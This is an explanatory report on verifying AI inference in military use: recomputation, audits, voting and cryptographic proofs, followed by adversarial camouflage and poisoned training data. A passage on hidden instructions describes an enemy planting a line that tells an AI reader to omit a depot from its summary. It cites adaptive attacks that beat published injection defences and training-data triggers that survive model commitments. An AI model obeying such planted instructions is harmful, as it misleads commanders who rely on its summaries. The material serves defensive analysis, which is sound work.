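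On Llama-2-7B, the server took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace and the checker took 12.4 milliseconds to test a path, while a full cryptographic proof of the same inference took 388 seconds to produce. The evidence for one path is about 3.4 megabytes, which is manageable in a data centre but far too much for the drone's radio. The evidence also exposes some of the weights and activations, so the checker must be cleared to see them.

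The protocol reliably detected a server that ran a different model and submitted that model's real trace. The researchers also tried to forge traces by adjusting the internal numbers until they fitted a false output. In about 3.5 million tests, no forgery came close to passing. A second attack, which swapped the most and least likely tokens, left a discrepancy about a tenth as large but still measurable.

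These results cover particular attacks, and Anchuri and colleagues leave security against an arbitrary cheater as an open problem for language models. An intruder who falsifies only one number in a layer of N numbers is caught only if the path crosses that number, so one path detects the change with a probability of at most 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 numbers, the checker would need more than 12,000 paths to have a 95% chance of detecting the change.

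*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran et al., 2026) describes a different method, in which the server works on an encrypted prompt that it cannot read. The user hides three extra tokens at random positions and compares the model's scores for them with a stored list. Rounding changed these scores by at most 10.9 in total, while training the model for a single step on one example changed them by at least 471. The method usually misses a server that skips only a few tokens. A server that invents the values for one position in a 1,000-token prompt passes 99.7% of the time. Computing on encrypted prompts is also much slower than ordinary inference.

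### Two servers and a referee

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for two servers that run the same model on the same input. If their outputs differ, a referee with little computing power can find out which server is wrong, provided that at least one is honest.

Suppose the computation has a million steps. Both servers first commit to their values for every step, together with a running hash of everything before it. The referee compares the two entries at step 500,000. Because the hash covers all earlier steps, the first disagreement comes later if the entries match, and at that step or before if they differ. The referee keeps halving the remaining range this way, and after about 20 comparisons only one step is left. The referee recomputes that step with the approved weights and accepts the server whose value is right.

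Two honest servers that round differently would also disagree, and the referee would then reject one of them over a difference in the last digit. The servers therefore need either the matching conditions that Cankaya lists or a rule for acceptable differences. *TAO* (2025) provides such a rule by setting error limits for each operation in the model, though an intruder could still make changes within those limits.

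If both servers give the same false answer, there is no dispute and the referee never checks it. One intruder with access to both servers could cause this, so the servers should have different administrators and, if possible, be on different networks.

A larger pool of machines makes this harder. In Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, a random draw picks the machines that check each result, and one honest checker is enough to expose a false one. If f of n machines are corrupt, the probability that all k chosen checkers are corrupt is

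P = C(f, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k machines from n. With 20 machines, 4 of them corrupt, and 3 checkers, this is 4/1,140, or 0.35%. The system also gives checking jobs the same form as ordinary ones, so a corrupt machine cannot behave well only when it is checking.

| Check | What the checker needs | Cheating it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recomputation | The model, the input and a matching GPU or an emulator | The same fault on both machines |
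| TOPLOC | The model, the input and the records | Text that the model read but did not write; possibly 8-bit arithmetic |
| Token check with a shared seed | The model, the input and the seed | Swaps between near-equal tokens; possibly one changed word |
| Random path | Commitments to the weights and the trace | A forgery confined to a few numbers |
| Hidden tokens | A stored list of scores and encrypted inference | A server that skips some tokens |
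| Two servers | One honest server and a referee | Two servers that give the same false answer |

### Freivalds' test for matrix products

Most of the work in running an AI model consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a product without repeating the multiplication in 1977. Given matrices A and B and a claimed product C, the checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

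A(Br) = Cr

Take this example:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server claims (43, 51) for the second row.

If the checker picks r = (2, 3), then Br = (28, 38) and A(Br) = (104, 236), while Cr = (104, 239). The second entries differ, so the claim is false. With r = (2, 0), both results would have been (38, 86) and the checker would have missed the error.

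A correct product always passes. To bound the chance that a wrong product passes, the checker uses whole numbers and keeps only remainders after division by a prime p, as in the toy RSA signature. If C is wrong, at least one row of AB − C contains a nonzero entry. Whatever the other entries of r are, exactly one of the p possible values for the matching entry makes that row times r equal zero. The test therefore accepts a wrong product with probability at most 1/p, the bound *Maverick* (2026) gives. For p = 2,147,483,647, that is less than one in two billion, and repeating the test with a new r squares the probability.

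*Secure Private and Adaptive Matrix Multiplication Beyond the Singleton Bound* (2021) counts three products of a matrix and a list: Br, A(Br) and Cr. For n × n matrices, each takes n² multiplications, while the standard method for computing AB takes n³. The saving is therefore

n³ / 3n² = n/3

For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, recomputing the product takes about 68.7 billion multiplications, while checking it takes about 50 million, or 1,365 times fewer. The speedup is usually smaller because the checker still has to read all three matrices.

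The server must not have r in advance. If it had r = (2, 3), it could return (46, 48) as the second row, which would give the correct 236. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore fixes the claimed product before drawing r.

The bound also requires exact arithmetic. For ordinary products computed on a GPU, the test can only check that the result is "sufficiently accurate" (*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, 2026), so small changes may pass. A detector with 8-bit weights and inputs avoids this problem because its products and sums are whole numbers.

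*Maverick* points out that checking saves no work when the server multiplies a matrix by a single list, because the check takes as much work as the multiplication. Language models do this kind of multiplication when they write one token at a time. *Slalom* (2018) avoids the problem by doing part of the check's calculation in advance. A model's weights stay the same between inputs, so the checker can reuse the result as long as r stays secret.

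*Slalom* uses Freivalds' test to let a trusted execution environment check work it hands to a fast but untrusted processor. This could help the drone, whose detector runs on an accelerator outside the protected area. The protected area could check each layer's products before signing the detection. *Slalom* finds the test worthwhile even on a single input for the convolutions common in image detectors. But the protected area would have to receive every layer's results and do the simpler steps between layers itself, which may be too much for a very small chip.

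### Three machines that vote

Comparing the results of two machines can reveal an error but not which machine made it. With three machines, a voting circuit can accept any answer that at least two of them give, so the system keeps working after one fails. Aircraft and spacecraft have long used this arrangement to tolerate faulty parts.

If each machine fails independently with probability q, the probability that two or more fail on the same result is

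3q² − 2q³

If each machine is wrong once in 1,000 results, at least two are wrong together about three times in a million. The vote accepts a false result even less often, because the two machines would also have to make the same mistake. Voting is therefore a strong defence against silent hardware errors and stray radiation. However, voting triples the weight and power use of the drone's computer, and the voting circuit must be reliable.

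The formula doesn't apply when the failures have a common cause. If technicians load the same corrupted model onto all three machines, they will all produce the same false results and the vote will be unanimous. A shared software bug or a doctored frame has the same effect. Checking the weights' hash on each machine detects a swapped file, but not a model that was already poisoned when officials approved it.

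Using chips from different makers reduces the risk of a shared hardware flaw, but the chips round differently, so the circuit has to vote on the label and a range of scores instead of exact bits. Three different models would be less likely to share a hidden trigger, but they would sometimes disagree even when none had been corrupted, and officials would have to approve all three.

### How many results to check

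Checking every result may cost too much, so many schemes check a random sample. If a fraction p of the results is corrupted, the probability that k random checks find at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of results hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of results corrupted | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
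|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Cankaya estimates that recomputing 3,200 requests a day from a large model would take about 30 server processors, even with the slow emulation program. If 0.1% of the records were false, recomputing that many requests would have a 96% chance of revealing it.

Sampling is much weaker against a rare attack. An audit that checks a random 5% of results will miss a single corrupted result 95% of the time. In a campaign with 13,000 targets, auditors would check 650 and probably miss the one an enemy had planted. To have a 95% chance of finding it, they would have to check 95% of the targets.

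Sampling also takes time. A headquarters that produces 300 results a day and audits 5% of them checks 15 a day, so it needs 20 days to check 300. If 1% of all results were corrupted, officers would have received about 60 of those by then.

Such odds are acceptable in commercial schemes because a cheating company wants to save money on every request. *IMMACULATE* (2026), for example, describes an auditor who sends requests that look like any other customer's, then demands proof of how closely the answers follow the promised model. The evidence of cheating becomes clear over many requests, and Anchuri and colleagues argue that a provider facing heavy penalties will not take the risk. An enemy who wants one missile to hit the wrong building needs only one false result, and contract penalties would not deter them.

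Before anyone acts on a result that could lead to a strike, an armed force should recompute it. Random audits are suitable for all other results, where the aim is to find a faulty chip or a long-running intrusion. A machine that the intruder does not control must randomly choose which results to audit, after the server has signed them.

Checking every output is practical in the headquarters example. If reading a finished text takes a fifth to a third of the work of writing it, the checks add 20% to 33% to the computation, and much less if the larger speed-up that Ong and colleagues report holds. The drone cannot use a spare computer at headquarters while its frames stay on board. If it has no second chip and cannot run Freivalds' test, the operator's best check before a strike is to send another drone to look.

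## Cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly

Recomputing a result requires both the model and the input, and some recipients may have neither. A country that ranks possible targets for an ally may refuse to share its classified model or the reports behind the ranking. With a proof of inference, the ally can still check the computation on an ordinary computer, without trusting a chip maker.

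The prover, in this case the country that runs the model, first publishes a commitment C to the weights. With each result, it then proves that there are weights w that match C and satisfy

y = F(w, x, r)

where x is the input, y is the output, F is the fixed sequence of calculations that makes up the model, and r is the seed for any random choices. If the input is secret, the prover commits to it as well, and the ally sees only the commitment.

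If officials have signed C, a valid proof supports the claims that the approved model ran and that its computation was correct. Changing the output afterwards invalidates the proof. The ally can also ask the prover to include a fresh random number, so that an old proof cannot pass as a new one. Showing that the input is authentic still requires a signature from the sensor.

Unlike an attestation, a proof also catches a defective chip, because the wrong numbers do not satisfy the equations.

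### Turning a model into equations

An ordinary hash would commit the prover to one set of weights, but the verifier must also check a few calculations on those weights without seeing them. The prover therefore expands the weights with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant data, and builds a hash tree over the result. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover from the company MoonMath.ai that uses a code in which the encoded versions of any two different lists of weights differ in at least half of their positions. A prover who answers from the wrong weights contradicts the commitment in many places, and the verifier finds one of them by checking a random sample of positions.

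The equations need exact numbers, but floating-point results depend on the chip and the batch size, as Cankaya found. The prover therefore uses an integer version of the model, with a fixed rule for every rounding. Suppose a layer has to divide 1,000 by 256 and round to the nearest whole number. The prover writes

1,000 + 128 = 4 × 256 + 104

and shows that the remainder, 104, is between 0 and 255. Only the answer 4 satisfies both conditions.

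As in the exact version of Freivalds' test, these systems keep only remainders after division by a prime p, which is 2,130,706,433 for Sable. A dishonest prover could therefore substitute p + 5 for 5, or the reverse, because both leave the same remainder. Solberg prevents this by proving a limit for every number in the computation. For instance, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers reaches at most about 537 million, well below p.

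### One round of sum-check

Most of the work in a layer consists of adding up products. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, lets a verifier check a long sum without computing it. Suppose that one number in a layer comes from four weights and four activations:

- The weights are 2, 1, 3 and 5.
- The activations are 1, 4, 2 and 3.

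The products are 2, 4, 6 and 15, so the prover claims a sum of 27. One round goes as follows:

1. The prover splits each list in half and blends the halves with a variable X. The weights become (2 + X, 1 + 4X) and the activations become (1 + X, 4 − X). Setting X = 0 gives the first half of each list, and X = 1 gives the second.
2. The prover multiplies the blended lists and sends the verifier s(X) = (2 + X)(1 + X) + (1 + 4X)(4 − X) = 6 + 18X − 3X².
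3. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed sum. Here 6 + 21 = 27.
4. The verifier picks a random value for X, say 3, and computes s(3) = 33. The prover now has to show that the lists blended at X = 3 also give 33. Those lists are (5, 13) and (4, 1), and 20 + 13 is indeed 33.

The first round replaced a claim about four products with a claim about two. A second round, with a random value of 2, reduces the lists to one number each, 21 and −2. The prover shows that 21 agrees with the commitment to the weights. The verifier multiplies the two numbers and checks that the product equals the value of the second round's polynomial at 2. A list of 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds, and the verifier receives only one short polynomial in each.

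Suppose a dishonest prover claims 28. The prover needs a polynomial that passes step 3, such as 6 + 19X − 3X², for which 6 + 22 = 28. At X = 3 this polynomial gives 36, while the blended lists give 33. The prover must then defend another false claim in the next round, and at the end the numbers contradict the commitment. Two different polynomials of this kind agree for at most two values of X, so the prover escapes in any one round with probability at most 2/p. For Sable's prime, that is less than one in a billion. Solberg draws the random values from a much larger set than the p remainders, which reduces the calculated error of the whole proof to 2⁻¹⁰³.

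The verifier checks a whole matrix product by first combining all its entries into one sum with random multipliers, much as Freivalds' test does. Each sum-check ends with a claim about the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. The verifier therefore works backwards through the model until it reaches the original input.

In practice, the prover computes each random value as a hash of everything in the proof so far, instead of receiving it from the verifier, so it cannot choose a polynomial to suit the value that follows. The proof is a single file that anyone can check later. The polynomials reveal a little about the weights, so a zero-knowledge system adds random masks to hide this information.

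### Table lookups for the other steps

Models also contain steps that are hard to express with additions and multiplications. Image detectors often replace negative numbers with zero, and language models compute exponentials. For each such function, the prover and the verifier agree on a table of all permitted input-output pairs, such as (−3, 0) and (5, 5) for the detector's function. The prover then shows that every pair in the computation appears in the table.

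A widely used method, LogUp, turns this into a comparison of two sums. Suppose the rows of the table, each coded as one number, are 1, 2 and 3, and that the layer used row 2 twice and row 3 once. Then for every X

1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3) = 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3)

The left side has one term for each lookup, and the right side has one term for each row, multiplied by the number of times the layer used that row. At X = 5, both sides equal 7/6. If the layer had used a false pair with the code 9, the left side would include 1/(X − 9), and no set of counts on the right could make the two sides equal except at a few values of X. The verifier picks X only after the prover has committed to the lookups and the counts.

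Large models cause a problem even for this method. Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens in a model with 32 billion weights, which is more than 300 times p. Because the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by p, p copies of the same term add up to zero, so a prover could hide a false pair by using it exactly p times. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most about 1.07 billion, each with its own counts.

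### DeepProve

Lagrange Labs, which makes the prover DeepProve, has done the most to promote such proofs for military use. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the CCS security conference by Lagrange and three universities, reports proving about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and about 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

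Proving each token separately would repeat much of the work, so DeepProve certifies the finished sequence instead, much as TOPLOC checks a finished text.

At 86 tokens a minute, a 400-token report takes about 4.7 minutes to prove, or longer if the rate also counts prompt tokens. A headquarters that issued 300 such reports a day would keep the prover busy for more than 23 hours. A commander could act on a report at once and receive the proof a few minutes later, but during a strike on a moving target the proof would often come too late.

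When several machines share the work, DeepProve reaches 1,855 tokens a minute, which would cut the wait to 13 seconds. This rate is about 11 times the one for GPT-2 and 22 times the one for Gemma 3, but Gailly and colleagues' abstract does not name the model used. It also omits the hardware and the size of the Gemma 3 model, a family that ranges from 270 million to 27 billion weights, so the rates are of limited use for planning a larger system.

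*zkGPT*, which university researchers presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, combines several non-linear steps into one set of equations and rearranges the calculation so that more of it can run in parallel. Solberg puts its time for GPT-2 at about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor, and Gailly and colleagues describe it as a partial implementation for a single token. DeepProve's rate works out to about a third of a second per token, though the two systems may not have run on similar machines.

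Gailly and colleagues call DeepProve the first efficient system for proving that a model computed every token of an answer correctly. They say an earlier system, zkLLM, covers only parts of the computation. Solberg reports that zkLLM can produce proofs for models of up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, so whether DeepProve was first depends on what counts as a full inference.

### Faster provers in 2026

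Attestable, an Israeli start-up, published much higher speeds in August 2026. Three mathematicians founded the company in 2025, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examines the figures in the company's technical post. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion weights, Attestable's prover on a single H100 handled 53 tokens a second for one text of about 16,000 tokens, and 77 for four texts of about 4,000 each. The longer text would therefore take about five minutes.

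Attestable calls these "alpha results" and lists two limits. The prover accepts at most 16,000 of the 256,000 tokens that Gemma 4 can take in, and it converts matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. noze found that the company had not published the prover's memory needs, the name of its proof system, or an analysis of how likely the verifier is to accept a false proof. As of 12 August, outsiders had no public software with which to repeat the tests. The figures are plausible, since later systems reach similar speeds, but an armed force could not approve a security tool on that evidence.

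Anthropic released one of those later systems, FlashProve, with its code on 2 November. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are used to produce each token. The only previous proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

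FlashProve's best-known speed, about 110 tokens a second, applies to batches of 24 requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 17 tokens a second for a single request. A request of 1,024 tokens, the longest the system accepts, therefore takes about a minute to prove on its own. In a full batch of such requests, every recipient waits almost four minutes. In batches, one H100 could prove 300 of them in about 46 minutes.

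| | Attestable | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| GPU | One H100 | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Tokens proved per second | 53 to 77 | 17 alone, 111 in batches | 41 to 44 for one text |
| Longest text in the tests | About 16,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | 4.6 to 8.3 MB | 18.8 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
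| Time to check | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes, according to the company | Yes | No |
| Code is public | No (12 August) | Yes | Yes |

All three systems suit the headquarters better than the drone, because the prover needs a large GPU and the proofs are too big for a weak radio link. At headquarters, the length limits matter more than the speeds. Three hundred reports of 400 tokens each come to 120,000 tokens, so the model would have to summarise them in batches, with a proof for each batch and another for the step that combines the summaries.

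Proofs also take far more computation than the other checks. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and Solberg puts Sable's at 41 to 50 times. Recomputing a finished text adds 20% to 33%. An armed force that has both the model and the input should therefore recompute, and reserve proofs for recipients who may not have one or the other.

Proofs also differ in what they cover. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that a FlashProve proof normally checks only the next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser rule than requiring each to be the model's top choice. FlashProve would also accept a reply that had been cut short, so an intruder could delete the last sentence of a summary, perhaps the one that places a school beside the target. A Sable proof covers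 the whole reply, along with the random choices made in generating it and the rule for stopping.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they can leak a secret model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, which would take a little over two months at 300 proofs a day. As it stands, Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

Mistakes in the software are another risk. FlashProve's designers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that their protocol accepts only true statements and hides the weights. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version and the code may not match exactly. The designers therefore wrote a second, slower verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. Errors in the prover are less dangerous for certification because they cannot make a sound verifier accept a false result, but they could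 still leak the weights.

### The integer version and the model in service

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that systems such as zkGPT and FlashProve prove the output of an integer approximation, not of the model that serves customers. The two versions round differently, so an honest server may be unable to prove its own answer when the text is long or two candidate tokens score almost equally. Refusing to provide a proof can also leak information, because whether a proof is possible depends on the model's hidden activations.

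Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different token from the ordinary model at 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve, Solberg reports disagreement at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of texts. A different token is not necessarily worse, and Sable's versions of two later Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. But a different token in a list of targets could change a place name.

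An armed force can avoid the mismatch by deploying the integer version. Officials then have to test that version and sign its commitment, as they would for any model shrunk to fit a smaller chip. For the drone's detector, this may require little change, because small chips often use 8-bit integers already.

Song's alternative does not change the model. The server records its activations, and the prover then proves that each calculation in a random sample is correct to within a set tolerance for rounding. With the default settings, however, the server could falsify just under half of the calculations or just under half of the tokens with no guarantee of detection. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and increases the work of proving about 6.6 times. Song explicitly leaves small changes to the output out of scope, so the method, like other random audits,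 is weak against an enemy who needs only one false result.

### Lagrange's defence announcements

Lagrange Labs presents DeepProve as ready for military use. Its November 2025 press release, *Lagrange Demonstrates Verifiable AI Autonomy in Anduril Lattice SDK Environment*, describes a test with software from Anduril, an American maker of drones and other weapons. Lattice is Anduril's system for connecting sensors, vehicles and operators, and outside developers use the SDK to write programs for it.

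In the demonstration, the first AI step judged whether an approaching object needed immediate action. The second chose between evading, intercepting and watching it, based on the threat level and distance. The third converted that choice into a direction, speed and position. DeepProve then produced proofs that the authorised models had made these decisions. Lagrange counts four "decision layers" that each generated a proof, but the fourth is the proof itself.

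The demonstration shows that DeepProve can exchange data with programs built for Lattice and attach proofs to a chain of decisions. This matters because a method that works in a laboratory may be hard to fit into existing military software. Lagrange also says the system works "in real time" and "at tactical speed", but gives no proving time, model size or hardware. The models may well have been small. Choosing one of three actions from a threat level and a distance takes far less computation than finding a truck in an image, so a fast proof of the first would reveal little about how quickly the second could be proved.

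The company calls this a "production demonstration", although it took place in a developers' environment. The announcement mentions no drone in flight, no radio link and no attempt to deceive the system. Lagrange also says the proofs cover "verified data". A proof can show that the model used a particular input, but unless a sensor signed that input, an intruder could have made it up.

Lagrange Labs also says that Lockheed Martin has registered it as an approved supplier, and Defense and Munitions, a trade publication, carries similar text about Raytheon. Registration allows a company to do business with a contractor, but it is not an order. Neither announcement names a contract or a programme that uses DeepProve. The Raytheon text mentions the Patriot air-defence system and the Tomahawk cruise missile as possible uses and promises "mathematical certainty" for targeting calculations. However,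 a calculation done correctly with the outdated coordinates at Minab would also have produced a valid proof.

Lagrange describes its figures differently from one announcement to the next. In the Lattice release, it said it had generated 11 million proofs and verified 3 million AI inferences "in production". In the Lockheed release, it said it had generated more than 11 million proofs "across production defense environments". Neither release explains the change from production in general to defence. Lagrange also claimed a "158x" advantage in verification speed in the first release, but a "158x performance advantage" in the second. The paper by Gailly and colleagues makes a narrower claim, that DeepProve proves language models 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems.

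The most useful later step was Lagrange Labs' release of the code for DeepProve's prover and verifier, with benchmarks and examples that include image models. An armed force can now measure DeepProve on its own detector and hardware without relying on the company's figures. The release raises the total to more than 12 million proofs, but that count does not show that anyone used them in a military operation.

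### Proofs between allies

The Lockheed announcement also proposes that members of a coalition exchange results with proofs, and keep their raw data and models to themselves. The receiving country first has to decide which commitment to accept, since it cannot examine the weights behind it. One way to do this has three steps:

1. The owner commits to the model.
2. The ally chooses test images and sends them to the owner, who returns the model's answers with proofs. The ally works out the error rate.
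3. During operations, the ally accepts only results whose proofs refer to the same commitment.

The owner cannot prepare a special model for the test, because the commitment fixes the weights before the images arrive. If the model makes no mistake on 3,000 randomly chosen images, the ally can be 95% confident that its error rate on images of that kind is below 0.1%. The proofs let the ally apply the test result to each later detection without seeing the model.

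The ally still has to trust the owner about the input. An owner who wanted a particular building destroyed could run the approved detector on an old or staged image and send a valid proof. To prevent this, the statement can include a check of the camera's signature, done inside the proof to keep the image secret. This adds computation, and the ally must have reason to believe that the camera's key is really in a camera.

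### Proofs between treaty partners

Rival states could use the same method to check compliance with an agreement about AI, such as a rule that certain data centres run only approved models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Constantin adds that regulators could check whether a provider's chips were serving approved models.

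A proof of one inference does not show what else a data centre is doing. A state could prove every answer from a permitted model while running a forbidden one in the same data centre. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore starts with devices that record the traffic on a data centre's network. The operator commits to these records, and inspectors check a random sample, preferably by repeating the computation on isolated machines. Zero-knowledge proofs are a tentative "plan B", for use if they mature and become the better choice.

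*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the gap between proving and running a model has narrowed over two years, and that real-time proofs for the most advanced models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. For an armed force that checks its own servers, recomputation would still take less computing power than proofs. Rivals might accept the extra computation of proofs, because recomputation would require isolated machines that hold one side's secret weights, and both sides would have to trust the protection of those machines.

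### Why knowing the model does not settle how it behaves

A proof identifies which committed model ran, but people can only predict that model's behaviour from tests. The ally's 3,000 images support a conclusion about similar images taken in similar conditions, but not about a season, sensor or type of camouflage missing from the test. They would also be unlikely to expose a hidden trigger, because an enemy who had poisoned the training data before the commitment would choose a pattern that ordinary images do not contain. The proof for an image with the trigger would still be valid, because the committed model did give the wrong answer.

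Secrecy makes this harder to resolve. An armed force with its own copy of a model can examine the weights and invent new tests whenever it likes. An ally with only a commitment depends on the owner to run each test, and the owner may refuse one that would reveal a weakness. Countries in joint operations should therefore agree in advance how many further tests the ally may request, and which changes in conditions entitle it to more.

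The proof is most useful after something goes wrong. If a detector labels an ambulance as a missile launcher, the owner cannot deny that the model gave that answer or blame a different version. Both countries can rerun the case against the same commitment and stop using the model until they find the cause.

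## Checking for false inputs and poisoned training data

Signatures, attestations, recomputation and proofs are evidence of how a result came from an input, but not that the input is a fair picture of the world. Suppose an enemy covers the roof of a missile launcher with a printed pattern designed to confuse image detectors. The drone's camera photographs the launcher and signs the frame. The approved detector runs correctly and gives the launcher a score of 0.22, below the reporting threshold of 0.50, so the drone signs a record with the output "no vehicle". The record would pass all of these checks even though the launcher is there.

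An adversarial input is one that someone has altered on purpose so that an intact model gives a wrong output. An enemy can also poison the model much earlier, by putting false or malicious examples in its training data. Tests can detect both attacks, but all of them miss some cases.

### Why a small change can mislead a detector

A detector's score combines many small contributions. A simplified detector might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add the products. If random noise raises or lowers every pixel by 0.01, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can lower every pixel with a positive weight and raise every pixel with a negative one by the same amount. These effects add up, so the score falls by 1, a hundred times as much. Real detectors have many layers, but an attacker with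 a copy of the model can still calculate which way to change each pixel.

An enemy on the ground can change only the scene in front of the drone's camera, not the pixels in its images. A pattern meant to fool the drone's image recognition must therefore still work after being printed, from whatever height and angle the drone flies at, and in whatever light there is.

### Patches and camouflage seen from the air

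Experiments with printed patterns have produced different results for how much of the effect remains after printing. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) first pasted a pattern onto car roofs in digital images, which lowered the detector's accuracy score from 56% to 6%. A random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20%, so covering the roof accounted for most of the drop.

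They then printed the patterns, placed them on and around real cars, and filmed the cars from about 40 and 60 metres up. The detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the pattern's position, the light and the site. The same reductions would lower the drone's score of 0.91 to between 0.18 and 0.68, so with a threshold of 0.50 the drone would miss the truck in some conditions and report it in others. The researchers designed the attack with full knowledge of YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, so the test favoured the attacker.

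Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) reported much weaker effects in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They simulated roof decals seen from 19 to 63 metres and compared each one with an ordinary design of the same size. Against four detectors, the adversarial pattern raised the attack's success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points. It worked better against some models that label every pixel in an image. One of these missed the vehicle in 69% of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Height weakens the attack because fine detail blurs. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide.

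They also printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them. In 21 trials at equivalent heights within the simulated range, the decal never hid the vehicle. By the formula used earlier for random audits, the true success rate could be as high as 13.3% at 95% confidence. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, which is below that limit, so the trial was too small to show whether printing weakened the attack.

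Much of the drone's protection comes from the enemy not knowing what its camera will see. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 known digital images, the patterns hid all 24 vehicles. A single pattern meant for every vehicle and view hid 42% of them. An enemy can photograph and study the view of a fixed camera above a checkpoint, so that camera is easier to fool than a drone on an unpredictable route.

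Covering the whole vehicle also helps the attacker, because part of the pattern is then visible from every side. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that full camouflage on a 1:18 scale model succeeded in 66% to 73% of physical tests, depending on the type of detector. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents clothing in military colours designed to defeat the Faster R-CNN detector. In digital tests, the clothing hid the wearer from that detector 93% of the time, from YOLOv8 66% and from YOLOv3 40%. Keeping a detector secret therefore reduces the danger but does not remove it, and an attacker may be able to identify the detector from a captured drone.

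An enemy may not need any of this mathematics, because ordinary disguise can make a detector label a hostile boat as harmless without any access to the model. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have attacked with fishing boats, and some of their drone boats carried dummies that looked like a crew. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied how a shore camera might recognise explosive drone boats. Digitally simulated patches on the hull hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, but they never made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless in 420 tested configurations.

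### Instructions hidden in reports

In the headquarters example, an adversarial input can be a single sentence. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and it sometimes follows instructions contained in the data. An enemy who expects someone to intercept a message could add a line telling any AI reader to leave the northern depot out of its summary. The report would be authentic and the certificate for the summary would be valid, even if the summary left out the depot.

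Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against hidden instructions and related attacks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The designers had mainly used fixed attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues adapted theirs to each defence. Image detectors may likewise miss far more attacks when the attacker has studied the detector than they did in tests where the attacker ignored it.

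### SABER

The US military is only beginning to test such attacks under realistic conditions. According to *SABER*, a page from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. The SABER programme is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses.

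Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme manager's presentation to bidders, sets out two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a driverless ground vehicle by deceiving the AI that interprets its surroundings. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The team can combine objects placed in the scene with hacking and electronic warfare. The programme scores its effectiveness as

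E = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

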